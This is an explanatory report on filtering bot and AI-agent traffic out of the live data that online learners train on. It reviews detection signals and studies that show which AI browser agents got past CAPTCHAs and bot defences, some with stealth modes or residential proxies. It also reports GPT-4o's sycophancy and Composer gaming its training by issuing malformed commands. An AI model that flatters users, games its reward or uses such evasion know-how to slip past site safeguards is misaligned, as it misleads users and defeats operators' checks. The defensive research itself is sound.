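# Detecting bots and AI agents in the live traffic that online learners train on

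## Which models learn from live traffic, and why does it matter who produced it?

Most machine-learning models are trained before release and then stay unchanged until the next version. An online learner is a deployed model that its developers keep updating based on what its own users do. The model behind a video app's feed is a familiar example, and at least one maker of programming software now trains language models the same way. Developers train these models on the interaction stream, which is the time-ordered record of users' clicks, ratings, edits and messages.

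Some of those users are programs. A program can watch a video, rate an answer or fill in a form, and the record it leaves may look just like a person's. A developer who wants a model that serves people therefore needs a filter to control which events update it. How much harm the filter's mistakes do depends on how the model learns.

### One event through the loop

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. When a person taps "like" on a short video, the servers write the like to a log of user actions. Another log holds the features, meaning the data the system had about the viewer and the video when it made the recommendation. A program called the joiner uses a key unique to each request to pair the action with its features, and the pair becomes a training example of what a person did given those features. Some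 people take days to act, such as when they see a product on Monday and buy it on Thursday, so the joiner keeps unmatched features on disk until the action appears in the log. A training machine reads the examples as they arrive, adjusts the model's parameters and regularly copies the changed ones to the machines that serve recommendations.

Most of those parameters are in embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user, one video or some other item. Monolith copies recently changed embeddings across about once a minute. The neural network's own weights change more slowly, and Monolith copies them once a day. So a like at noon can change what the feed offers other people a few minutes later. Their reactions to what the updated model picked then go into the log too.

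Automated traffic is worse for an online learner than for a model trained once on a fixed dataset, because the online learner's outputs affect which examples it trains on next. A burst of likes from a script adds wrong examples and also changes which videos real people see, which in turn changes which genuine reactions are available to correct the error.

The filter belongs somewhere between the log and the training machine, and companies have a commercial reason to give it very little time. Liu and colleagues measured how much frequent updates improve a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one. On a public dataset of advertising clicks, AUC was around 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every half hour. Those gains are small, but in a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, online training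 improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

Monolith dates from 2022, but its design is still current. *TAGR* (2026) describes the live-stream advertising system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, which trains continually on streaming feedback and serves more than 400 million people a day. Some recommenders update less often, and *OneRec-Think* (2025), also from Kuaishou, reports one update a day. A filter has hours to check an event before the model trains on it if updates are daily, but minutes at best on Monolith's schedule.

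Liu and colleagues describe a filter that saves memory by excluding user and item IDs that have occurred too few times. A busy script's user ID would easily pass this filter. Their paper mentions no step that removes automated traffic, but ByteDance may still have one, since companies have good reason to keep such steps secret.

### Language models that train on their users

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and which they reject. The post gives a simplified version of the reward, the number that training tries to push up. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance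 is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore speak up when it has at least a one-in-four chance of being useful and otherwise keep quiet. The reward in actual use is more complicated, and also takes account of the size of a suggestion.

The training method needs examples that the current version of the model produced, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain wrote. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

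The simplified reward shows why it matters whether a person or a script accepted a suggestion. Suppose people accept suggestions at rate p, and a share c of the events comes from a script that accepts everything. The script acts in the same situations as people do, and nothing in the data distinguishes its events from theirs. The learner then sees an acceptance rate of (1 − c)p + c, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive once p exceeds (0.25 − c)/(1 − c). With c at 5%, this threshold falls from 25% to about 21%, and human programmers start to see suggestions that the learner would otherwise have withheld. If the script ignores every suggestion instead, the threshold rises only to about 26%. The same volume of automated traffic moves the threshold about three times as far in the first case because of how the reward weighs acceptance against rejection. Estimating the harm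 therefore requires knowing what the bots do as well as how much of the traffic they produce. This is arithmetic on Jain's example, not a measurement of Cursor's real traffic.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Software in the editor turns users' responses into reward signals, drawn from billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The training system uses these signals to adjust all the model's weights, and engineers test the result for regressions and release it if it passes. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied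 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer sometimes issues a malformed command, and Cursor at first discarded those examples from training. Because a discarded example could never bring a penalty, training pushed the model towards malformed commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures. The problem didn't involve bots, but a bot filter also discards examples, and the same thing could happen if the model's own behaviour influences which ones are discarded. For example, bad answers might make people resend requests so quickly that the filter mistakes them for bots.

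Neither Cursor post describes a filter against automated users.

ChatGPT is a looser case because OpenAI does not update it continuously. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, each of which staff trained, tested and chose to release. The update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

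The episode shows that a user-feedback signal can help change a large model's behaviour substantially without the usual checks catching it. The offline tests looked good, and so did the trial on a small number of users, although OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. OpenAI mentions no automated traffic and does not treat the thumbs ratings as the only cause, so the episode should not be counted as bot damage. But where the same kind of feedback is used both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, fake feedback would corrupt both the training and the release decision.

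### Who else is in the stream

Traffic comes from humans, scripted bots and AI agents. A scripted bot follows fixed instructions. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simple scrapers, which download a page's text but cannot run its code, from programs that control a real browser through an automation framework such as Selenium or Playwright. A simple scraper puts load on the server but usually leaves no likes or ratings for a learner to train on, because the code that records them never runs. A script in a real browser can click, scroll and fill in forms. An AI agent generally uses a real browser too, but a language model reads the page and chooses the next action instead of following steps written in advance.

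Programs generate traffic for different reasons. Some operators are hostile and want to change what the model learns, a practice known as feedback poisoning. Far more automated traffic is probably incidental. A price-comparison script, an uptime monitor or a company's own automated test may open items and trigger events without being intended to influence the recommender. Pogorelec (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, reports that scraping made up 70.9% of the traffic that DataDome, a seller of bot protection, classed as bad bots. Scraper operators want the data and aren't trying to influence the model. Other programs act for a person. When an agent orders a particular brand of coffee because its owner asked for it, its clicks reflect the owner's preference.

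The source of traffic doesn't determine the motive behind it. A paid reviewer is human but hostile, and an AI agent may be running an errand or committing fraud. Delegated agents are also no longer a curiosity. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026), which again uses DataDome's figures, covers the first days of Muse, a personal agent from Meta that works in a browser on a cloud machine and became fully available on September 22, 2026. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to logins, payments, shopping carts, forms and similar pages, with forms making up about four fifths of those requests. People use such pages to take actions, and interaction streams are made up of those kinds of actions.

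Estimates of how much web traffic is automated depend on which requests and which websites are counted. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of all websites, put the figure at 57.6% in June 2026, according to IBM's *The web's top user?* TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) took a figure of 35.2% for the same month from the same Cloudflare service. Both can be right, because the higher figure covers only requests for web pages themselves and leaves out video, games and mobile apps, as VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* explains. A person who opens a page also loads its pictures and scripts, while a crawler can take only the text, so people account for a larger share when all requests are counted. Across a different set of websites, the more than 75,000 sites of DataDome's customers, Pogorelec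 gives about 26.5% for the year to June 2026.

A deeper problem with all these percentages is that they come from a detector, which counts any bot it misses as a human. Avani Wildani, Cloudflare's former head of AI research, told Ma and Wong (*Bots outnumber humans online*, 2026) that the whole industry constantly struggles to distinguish bots from humans.

None of these figures describes an interaction stream, either. Most AI traffic consists of reading pages. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents (a label that in its reports includes crawlers) in the third quarter of 2026, and two Meta crawlers accounted for half of them. Browser-driving agents made only 58.2 million requests in September, though that was nearly five times the August figure. It would be a serious mistake to assume that half of all ratings come from bots because half of all page requests do. The share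 in a given stream could be far lower, or higher if somebody has a reason to target it, so developers can only find it by measuring that stream.

### Admitting a visitor, or learning from an event

Most tools for spotting bots come from website security, where operators use them to decide whether to let a visitor in. The decision has to be made while the visitor waits, and it is usually a yes or no. In Pogorelec's article, Jerome Segura of DataDome complains of "defenses that are still largely built around binary choices".

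A training filter determines whether the model learns from an event, and the visitor need not notice. The website can fill a delegated agent's coffee order and leave the purchase out of the training data. Filtering can also wait for more evidence. If an account's first ten clicks look ordinary and its next thousand do not, a learner that updates nightly can still drop the first ten, whereas a security check has already let the account in. The filter can also give a doubtful event half or a tenth of the normal weight.

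The filter in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had this kind of freedom, although it judged whether a user was really satisfied, not whether the user was real. A small language model worked on simulated shopping and customer-service tasks by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one design, the judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction. An attempt got full weight in training if the user clearly praised it, half weight if the approval was lukewarm, and none if the reaction was unclear. One cautious version of this judge gave a verdict on only 30% of the reactions in a test set. A shop could not turn away 70% of its customers because it was unsure about them, but a learner can skip that share of events and keep training.

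A filter can still harm the learner, either by leaving it too few lessons or by letting errors through. With a stricter version of the judge, four of five models stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks but then faded, because their lessons were clean but too few. Letting errors through was worse. With the cautious version, three of five models collapsed after the first night because the judge had counted polite thanks after a failed attempt as a sign of success. Over 97 two-week runs, a larger share of failures among the lessons was strongly associated with worse final performance (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The models were tiny by current standards and the users were simulated, so the numbers will not carry over to a commercial recommender, but both risks very likely will.

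Three quantities describe how well a filter handles automated traffic. Recall is the share of automated sessions that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of human sessions that it wrongly marks as automated. Residual contamination is the share of training events that still come from automated traffic after filtering. Vendors and researchers mostly report recall and the false positive rate because those describe the detector. Residual contamination is what affects the learner, and it also depends on how much automated traffic arrived before filtering.

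Recall is also measured in sessions, while contamination is measured in events. A detector may catch 99 out of 100 scripts, but if the remaining one clicks all night, it may contribute more training events than the people do. False positives are also harder to notice in a training filter. A person wrongly locked out of a website will complain or at least leave, and someone may notice, but a person whose data is wrongly filtered out keeps using the product while the model stops learning from them. If the filter's mistakes fall mainly on one group, such as people who browse by keyboard or with a screen reader, the model will gradually adapt to everyone else.

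## What do network, browser and rate signals reveal about a single visitor?

A server gets information about a visitor in stages. The IP address arrives with the first packet. The visitor's software then proposes terms for an encrypted connection in the TLS handshake and sends a request whose headers describe the browser. If the page contains a script and the browser runs it, the server can also collect details about the browser and the machine. The server can measure the request rate only after several requests have arrived.

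Fayolle and colleagues ran the broadest test of these layers on AI agents. Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, they sent 12 automated tools to ten honeysites, which are websites built to record visits whose origin the researchers already know. Three tools were simple scrapers (cURL, wget and scrapy) and three were automation frameworks (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer). The other six used language models: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and Crawl4AI. Some of these ran on the researchers' laptops and others in a vendor's cloud. The agents had to post a message through a form, except Crawl4AI, which only had to read an identifier off the page. The researchers made 40 of the 1,449 visits by hand.

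### The IP address

Public databases list which organisation holds each block of IP addresses, so a server can distinguish a data centre from a home broadband provider. Most people don't browse from data centres. Reputation services also list individual addresses that have sent spam or attacks.

Both kinds of list have trouble with bots designed to look human. In late 2023, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought visits to their own honeysite from 20 services that advertise realistic traffic, and received 507,080 requests (*FP-Inconsistent*, 2024). About 83% came from networks on public block lists, but a commercial list of individual addresses covered only 16%. Blocking whole networks would have caught far more of these bots, but it would also block real people who use some of the same networks.

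AI agents weaken the signal further. ChatGPT Agent was easy to spot because a reputation service labelled the addresses behind 88% of its visits as hosting. The service gave that label to only 1% of Skyvern's visits and 2% of those from BrowserUse's cloud version, which came through 34 and 35 different networks respectively. Both companies advertise residential proxies, which route a customer's traffic through devices in other people's homes.

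Timing can reveal such proxies. According to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026), many of them relay traffic at the TCP level, the protocol that sets up the basic connection. The server's TCP connection ends at the home device, while the TLS handshake goes all the way to the proxy customer's machine. If a TLS round trip takes much longer than a TCP one, the traffic is probably passing through a proxy.

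An agent running on its owner's computer already has a home IP address, so it doesn't need a proxy. Claude for Chrome, an extension that works inside the owner's browser, can also use the owner's cookies. An online learner may therefore receive the owner's and the agent's clicks from the same account and IP address, and a filter based on addresses must keep both or drop both.

### The TLS handshake

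The TLS handshake begins with the Client Hello, a message the visitor's software sends before encryption starts. It lists the TLS versions the software supports, its cipher suites (the combinations of encryption methods it can use) and its extensions, which are optional features. It usually also includes the name of the website and the application protocol, such as HTTP/2. These settings come from the software's networking code rather than the user's choices, so a Python script that claims to be Chrome will normally send a different Client Hello from Chrome's.

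JA4 is a widely used method for condensing the message into a short fingerprint. One that Fayolle and colleagues recorded reads `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd`. The first block is readable:

- `t` means that the connection runs over TCP (`q` would mean QUIC, a newer alternative).
- `13` stands for TLS version 1.3.
- `d` means that the message names a domain.
- `15` and `16` count the cipher suites and the extensions.
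- `h2` stands for HTTP/2.

The second block is a hash, a short code computed from the list of cipher suites, and the third is a hash of the extensions and signature methods. JA4 sorts the extensions before hashing them because Chrome sends them in random order.

This fingerprint appeared both when the researchers browsed by hand in Chrome and when they used Selenium, Playwright, Claude for Chrome, BrowserUse, Crawl4AI and Skyvern. These tools can all drive a real Chromium-based browser and so send that browser's Client Hello. In *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026) rate JA4's protection as high against ordinary scripts and low or absent against automation that uses a real browser.

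Their own classifier nevertheless reached an F1 score of 0.973 at separating bad bots from benign traffic. (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) That figure deserves little weight because the classifier's input contained much of the answer. The researchers labelled a record as a bad bot if its "application" field contained the word "bot", and then gave the classifier the same field.

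Cloud agents can still stand out at this layer. ChatGPT Agent was the only tool in the honeysite test to offer 28 cipher suites and just 12 extensions, and a classifier recognised it perfectly from JA4 alone. But the fingerprint describes OpenAI's cloud browser, which the company can change at any time.

### Headers and browser attributes

Every web request carries headers, short lines of text that describe the browser and what it is requesting. The User-Agent header names the browser and operating system, but any program can fake it. Detectors therefore look for headers that are inconsistent with each other.

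*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports several such contradictions among six agents. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, mostly presented itself as Microsoft Edge in the User-Agent header, but in 93% of its requests a second header gave the browser as HeadlessChrome, which is Chrome running without a visible window. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use broke the rules for another group of headers, which state why the browser is fetching something. For example, an image request marked as coming from no page breaks these rules, because browsers load embedded images from within a page. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents left out the language preference that browsers normally send. Skyvern's headers came closest to a person's.

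TCP packets can also contradict the headers, because operating systems build them in slightly different ways. *A Multi-Functional Web Tool for Comprehensive Threat Detection Through IP Address Analysis* (2024) recommends comparing the operating system inferred from the packets with the one named in the User-Agent header. A mismatch may mean that the header is false, or it may come from a proxy between the visitor and the server.

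A script in the page can collect far more, such as the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and the permissions the browser grants websites. By default, browsers controlled by Selenium, Playwright or Puppeteer also set a property called `navigator.webdriver`, and that property alone is enough to identify them as automated.

A visitor's signals can contradict each other, as ChatGPT Agent's sometimes did when Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, ran seven agents through flight booking, shopping and forum tasks. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V. It also reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, whether it claimed to be on a Mac or on Linux. A Mac user might have an unusual keyboard habit, but the whole set of signals is much harder to explain as coming from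 an ordinary Mac.

Venugopalan and colleagues automated the search for contradictions. Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, while bots that invent their attributes produce many more. They counted the combinations of values that each pair of attributes took in the purchased traffic, and turned suspicious combinations into rules. They also looked for attributes that changed over time on what should have been one device. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, had missed about 45% and 53% of the purchased requests. The new rules caught nearly half of the requests each detector had missed, which would lower the miss rates to roughly 23% and 29%.

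The rules wrongly flagged about 3% of real users' traffic, and discarding that much could harm a learner. If 1% of a stream is automated, a filter that discards 3% of the human events removes about three times as many human events as there are automated ones. The traffic also dates from 2023, before most of the agents discussed here existed.

Agents that run locally need to fake less of their browser fingerprint because it describes a real computer. In Wang and colleagues' test, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas browser agent all had the same fingerprint when run on the same Mac. The team's classifier reached an F1 of 0.82 using browser attributes, compared with almost 1 using typing, scrolling and mouse movement. No participant shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the participants used their own computers. An agent running on one of those computers could easily have had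 the same fingerprint as the participant.

### Request rate

Websites commonly limit how fast a visitor can send requests, and a token bucket is a standard way to do it. For example, each visitor might have a bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains one per second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

A script that starts with a full bucket and sends five requests a second spends five tokens and gains one, so it loses four a second. The bucket is empty after five seconds, when the server has accepted 25 requests. The server then refuses four out of every five requests. A person who opens several pages quickly and then reads for a minute doesn't reach the limit.

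An AI agent that acts once every six seconds won't hit the rate limit either. It gains six tokens for each one it uses, so its bucket is always full when it acts. In a full day, it can submit 14,400 ratings without a refusal. The operator could lower the limit below one action per six seconds, but people flicking through short videos would then hit it constantly.

Agents tend to be slow because a language model has to read the page and choose each action. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most tasks took up to three minutes, and Skyvern took up to ten to book a flight. Kang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agent sent short bursts of requests separated by long pauses, and that 7 of its 30 runs lasted about 700 seconds. A rate limit protects a learner from a crude flood of events but does little against a slow agent, and even less if an operator spreads the work over many accounts.

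### What the agents got past

Seven of the honeysites that Fayolle and colleagues built had one type of defence each, two combined several, and one had none. The simplest defences were robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask bots to stay away, and a filter that blocked known bots by their User-Agent header. These stopped only scrapy, which obeys robots.txt by default.

The other defences were more demanding. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores the browser and session in the background. Prosopo gives visitors a CAPTCHA to solve. Anubis makes the browser complete a calculation before it can enter, which is trivial for one visitor but takes a mass scraper a lot of computing. Cloudflare's Turnstile is a mostly invisible check, and the company also offers free settings that block suspected bots and AI crawlers.

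| Tool | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Anubis | Turnstile | Cloudflare bot settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, wget, scrapy | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Passed |
| Selenium, Playwright, Puppeteer | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Stopped | Passed |
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome | Passed | Passed with one of two models | Passed | Passed | Passed |
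| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Stopped | Passed |
| Skyvern | Stopped | Timed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| BrowserUse | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| BrowserUse, stealth mode | Stopped | Stopped | Passed | Passed | Stopped |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Passed | Stopped |
| Crawl4AI, stealth mode | Stopped | Stopped | Passed | Stopped | Passed |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome (with Sonnet 4.5) also passed both combinations of defences. The open-source combination (robots.txt, the User-Agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis) stopped every other tool except ChatGPT Agent. The Cloudflare combination stopped ChatGPT Agent but let through Skyvern and most of the ordinary BrowserUse configurations.

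The table may understate how well Cloudflare's settings work. They let even cURL through, probably because the researchers connected from a university. The settings appeared to block only traffic from known data centres, so they might have done better against bots running in the cloud. Some of the results marked "stopped" were also refusals by the agent. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing rules against getting around human-verification checks. An agent with a different model or different rules might not refuse.

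Stealth modes, which are supposed to hide automation, often made it easier to detect. BrowserUse passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's settings in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode, where it connected almost entirely from data-centre addresses with bad reputations. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. Crawl4AI's stealth mode altered the browser's description of itself, most often giving the version as Chrome 95 when it was running 145. It also reported a notification permission of "default", which is not a standard value for that setting, and added false referrers, the headers that name the page a visitor came from. However, it passed the Cloudflare settings that had stopped the ordinary version.

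A real browser's attributes agree with one another, so changing only a few of them creates contradictions. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome avoided detection better by using an ordinary Chrome installation on the user's machine.

Agents that passed a defence could still be identified afterwards. Using 1,370 of the visits, excluding the simple scrapers, the researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a visitor was a person or a particular kind of tool. The classifier was right 59.6% of the time with IP data, 45.4% with JA4 and 80.6% with both. Its accuracy was 93.1% with browser attributes, including headers, and 99.3% with all the layers combined.

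The 99.3% is not a reliable estimate of recall on a real stream, because all the human visits came from two Linux laptops, which also ran the local agents. The most common screen size in the human visits was 2560 × 1440, while OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome most often reported 1920 × 1080. A classifier could have learned to treat the larger screen as a sign of a human, but millions of people visit real websites on the smaller one.

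### Naming the agent system

Kang and colleagues set out to identify which agent system made a visit. They ran AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 30 times each on a seven-page site. For comparison, they recorded 30 people doing the same tasks and 30 runs of each of three conventional crawlers.

No network layer alone was enough to tell the agents and humans apart. The average F1 was 0.74 from TLS data, 0.79 from headers and 0.85 from the timing of requests. Gemini's F1 was zero on both TLS data and headers because it looked almost the same as Claude and ChatGPT in those layers. Clicks, typing and mouse movements separated all six agents and the humans perfectly in this test, as did all the features combined.

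Those features take time to accumulate. After three requests, the combined classifier had an F1 of just over 0.6. That is a weak basis for turning a visitor away, but a training filter can run after the session ends.

Using network signals alone, the classifier recognised humans with F1 scores of 0.97 for TLS and 0.95 for headers. It may partly have recognised the laptop, because all 30 participants used one of the researchers' laptops to protect their privacy. When the researchers removed features that could identify the machine or browser, the human score for TLS fell to 0.84, while the score for headers barely changed.

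The two studies' results also differ for ChatGPT's agent. Its TLS fingerprint was unique in the honeysite test, but Kang and colleagues' classifier scored only 0.46 on it using TLS data. The fingerprint most likely comes from the browser and host machine, which differed between the tests, rather than from the language model. A rule that detects "ChatGPT" in one set-up may therefore miss it in another. Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of the agents or on operators who adapt to it, and they expect its accuracy to decline as agents change.

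Identifying the system would help a developer who wants to treat delegated agents differently from other bots. But it would not reveal what the customer is using the system for, since Skyvern's TLS and header fingerprints can be the same whether it is ordering groceries or posting fake reviews.

### When no browser script can run

Many people reach a model through a phone app, a code editor or an API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests. There may be no web page, and so no script to report fonts or screen size. The server can still record the IP address, the TLS handshake, the headers, the timing of requests and the client's account or key. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) notes that content delivery networks, which sit between visitors and websites, already use such data to refuse requests, regardless of what a page script finds.

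These signals work well when visitors are expected to use a browser. The conventional crawlers in Kang and colleagues' study ran no scripts, yet TLS data alone identified them almost perfectly because their networking code differed from a browser's. On an API, the normal client is itself a program, so a Python fingerprint is ordinary and can't show whether a person typed the message or another program generated it.

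An official app gives its developer more signals to check. Apps tend to produce consistent TLS and header patterns, so a request labeled as coming from the app is suspicious if it has the fingerprint of a Python library. The developer can also have the app record taps and edits directly. But an agent that operates the real app on its owner's device will produce the same network fingerprint as the owner.

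The closest measurement for this situation is the 80.6% accuracy that Fayolle and colleagues got from IP and TLS data together. Their visitors all used browsers, so the figure is only a rough guide to app or API traffic. Most of the errors involved tools running on the researchers' own laptops, while the cloud agents were all classified correctly.

Some API customers run their own services and forward their users' messages to the model. The model's operator then sees the address and TLS fingerprint of the customer's server, however many people or bots are behind it. The operator can't apply these network checks to individual users unless the customer passes along information about them.

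## Do timing, typing and mouse movement give AI agents away?

In tests so far, timing, typing and mouse movement usually give AI agents away. All seven agents that Wang and colleagues studied moved the pointer to each button in a single jump, and those that typed did so much faster and more evenly than people. Detecting agents in live traffic will probably be harder. The human samples in these tests were small or came from different tasks, and much of the signal comes from the software that operates the browser, which can change while the language model stays the same.

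### What a page can record

A browser notifies the page's scripts whenever a visitor presses or releases a key, moves or clicks the mouse, or scrolls. Each notification, called an event, has a time, and mouse events also have a position.

The basic measurements of typing are the time from one keystroke to the next (the gap) and how long each key stays down (the hold time). Both vary from letter to letter when a person types, but a program often keeps them nearly constant.

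The pointer path is the series of positions that the mouse passes through on its way to a click. People overshoot and correct themselves, so their paths are longer than they need to be. One measure of this is

efficiency = straight-line distance ÷ distance travelled.

If the pointer travels 500 pixels to reach a button 400 pixels away, the path's efficiency is 0.8. A straight path scores 1. A program can skip the path and place the pointer directly on the button, which also produces fewer mouse events. A person whose mouse produces 15 movement events a second will generate 900 in a minute, while an agent that clicks 20 times in that minute, with one movement event per click, will generate 20.

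Scrolling comes in bursts, each with a distance and a duration. A burst that covers 800 pixels in no measurable time is another kind of jump.

Researchers also measure the time to the first action and the gaps between later ones. Agents tend to alternate between long pauses and rapid actions because they wait for their language model. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) measures this rhythm as the share of gaps longer than one second. For example, if an agent's gaps are 6, 0.2, 0.3, 5 and 0.2 seconds, two of the five, or 40%, are long. People also pause to read and think, so long gaps alone don't identify an agent.

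### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues ran each agent about 1,000 times across their flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks, and collected 546 recordings of 56 undergraduates doing the same tasks. They computed 50 behavioural features for each recording and trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings to identify the agent or label the recording as human. Its average F1 on the remaining 20% was 0.999, compared with 0.82 using browser attributes.

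The typing measurements explain much of the difference. The table gives the average for each visitor, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Gap between keys (ms) | Hold time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Keystrokes | 120.4 (78.7) | 97.5 (27.1) |
| Skyvern | Direct filling, then keystrokes for the last 20 characters | 9.5 (0.8) | 11.3 (0.6) |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 (0.2) | 10.2 (0.9) |
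| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 (0.2) | 52.9 (0.5) |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct filling, or keystrokes on request | 0.6 (0.2) | 0.9 (0.2) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | None | 66.6 (34.5) |
| Comet | Pasting by program | None | 3.0 (1.7) |
| Atlas | Pasting by program | None | None |

(Manus is Meta's cloud agent, and Comet is a browser from the search company Perplexity. Comet's hold time comes from a keyboard shortcut it used on Windows.)

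Skyvern typed more slowly than the other agents, but the gaps between its keystrokes were still only about a thirteenth as long as the students' and barely varied. Hold time, which is how long a key stays down, is a less reliable sign of an agent. Manus held its keys for about half as long as the students did, but ChatGPT Agent's hold times varied more than the students' because it pressed Ctrl before V and released Ctrl after V.

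The agents that pasted text left no gaps between keystrokes to measure, but whether a recording contained a paste event was the most important behavioural feature in the classifier that also used browser attributes. That may not hold on other websites, since people paste text too and password managers fill in forms without typing.

An agent's typing can also depend on its instructions. On the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply instead of pasting it. Only Claude for Chrome changed its method, from filling the text box directly to using keystrokes.

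The AI agents Skyvern and Manus deleted about as often as the students made corrections, so deletions were not a sign of a human. Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because its language model had produced several versions. Manus pressed delete before filling in a field.

Mouse movement separated people from agents more clearly. For each click, every agent produced a single movement event at the target, then immediately pressed and released the button. The students produced continuous streams of movement.

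When scrolling, Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the part of a page they needed, probably because they could locate it in the page's underlying code. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in short bursts, which fits an agent that looks at one screenful at a time. The students scrolled longer and farther than most agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures.

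The classifier did worse on tasks it hadn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. These scores are averages over the seven agents and the humans, so some of the errors may have been one agent mistaken for another. Adding browser attributes raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents used the same computers and cloud services for all three tasks, and browser attributes would help less on unfamiliar machines.

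A classifier trained on agents booking flights may fail to detect agents rating videos, so a developer who wants to filter a recommender's training data should collect examples of agent behavior on the recommender itself.

The classifier also needed about three minutes of behaviour before its accuracy levelled off, or about one minute with browser attributes included. Some visits end sooner. If somebody opens a link, taps "like" and leaves, the filter has very little behaviour to classify.

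### The automation framework produces much of the signal

Choudhary and colleagues tested what happens when a detector has never seen an AI agent. They trained four classifiers to distinguish humans from scripted bots, and then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. The share of agent sessions that each classifier labelled as human depended heavily on its design:

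| Classifier | Agents passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer for tabular data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, so even related methods gave very different results.

The researchers then added "agent" as a third label and retrained. The F1 for agents rose to 1.000 in all 30 runs, with three types of classifier each tested on ten different splits of the data.

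The experiment by Choudhary and colleagues mainly shows that a detector needs examples of agents. They conclude that a detector with only two labels can't represent three kinds of visitor, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. XGBoost caught every agent when trained with only two labels, and adding the third label also meant training on agent sessions for the first time. The researchers acknowledge that a two-label detector trained with agents marked as bots would catch them too.

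The researchers started with 17 behavioural features and removed them one at a time to find out what the classifier was detecting. The rate of mouse movement events and the variation in click duration were enough to catch every agent with no false positives. The agents' clicks lasted less than 2 milliseconds, while people's clicks averaged about 110 milliseconds and varied by about 30.

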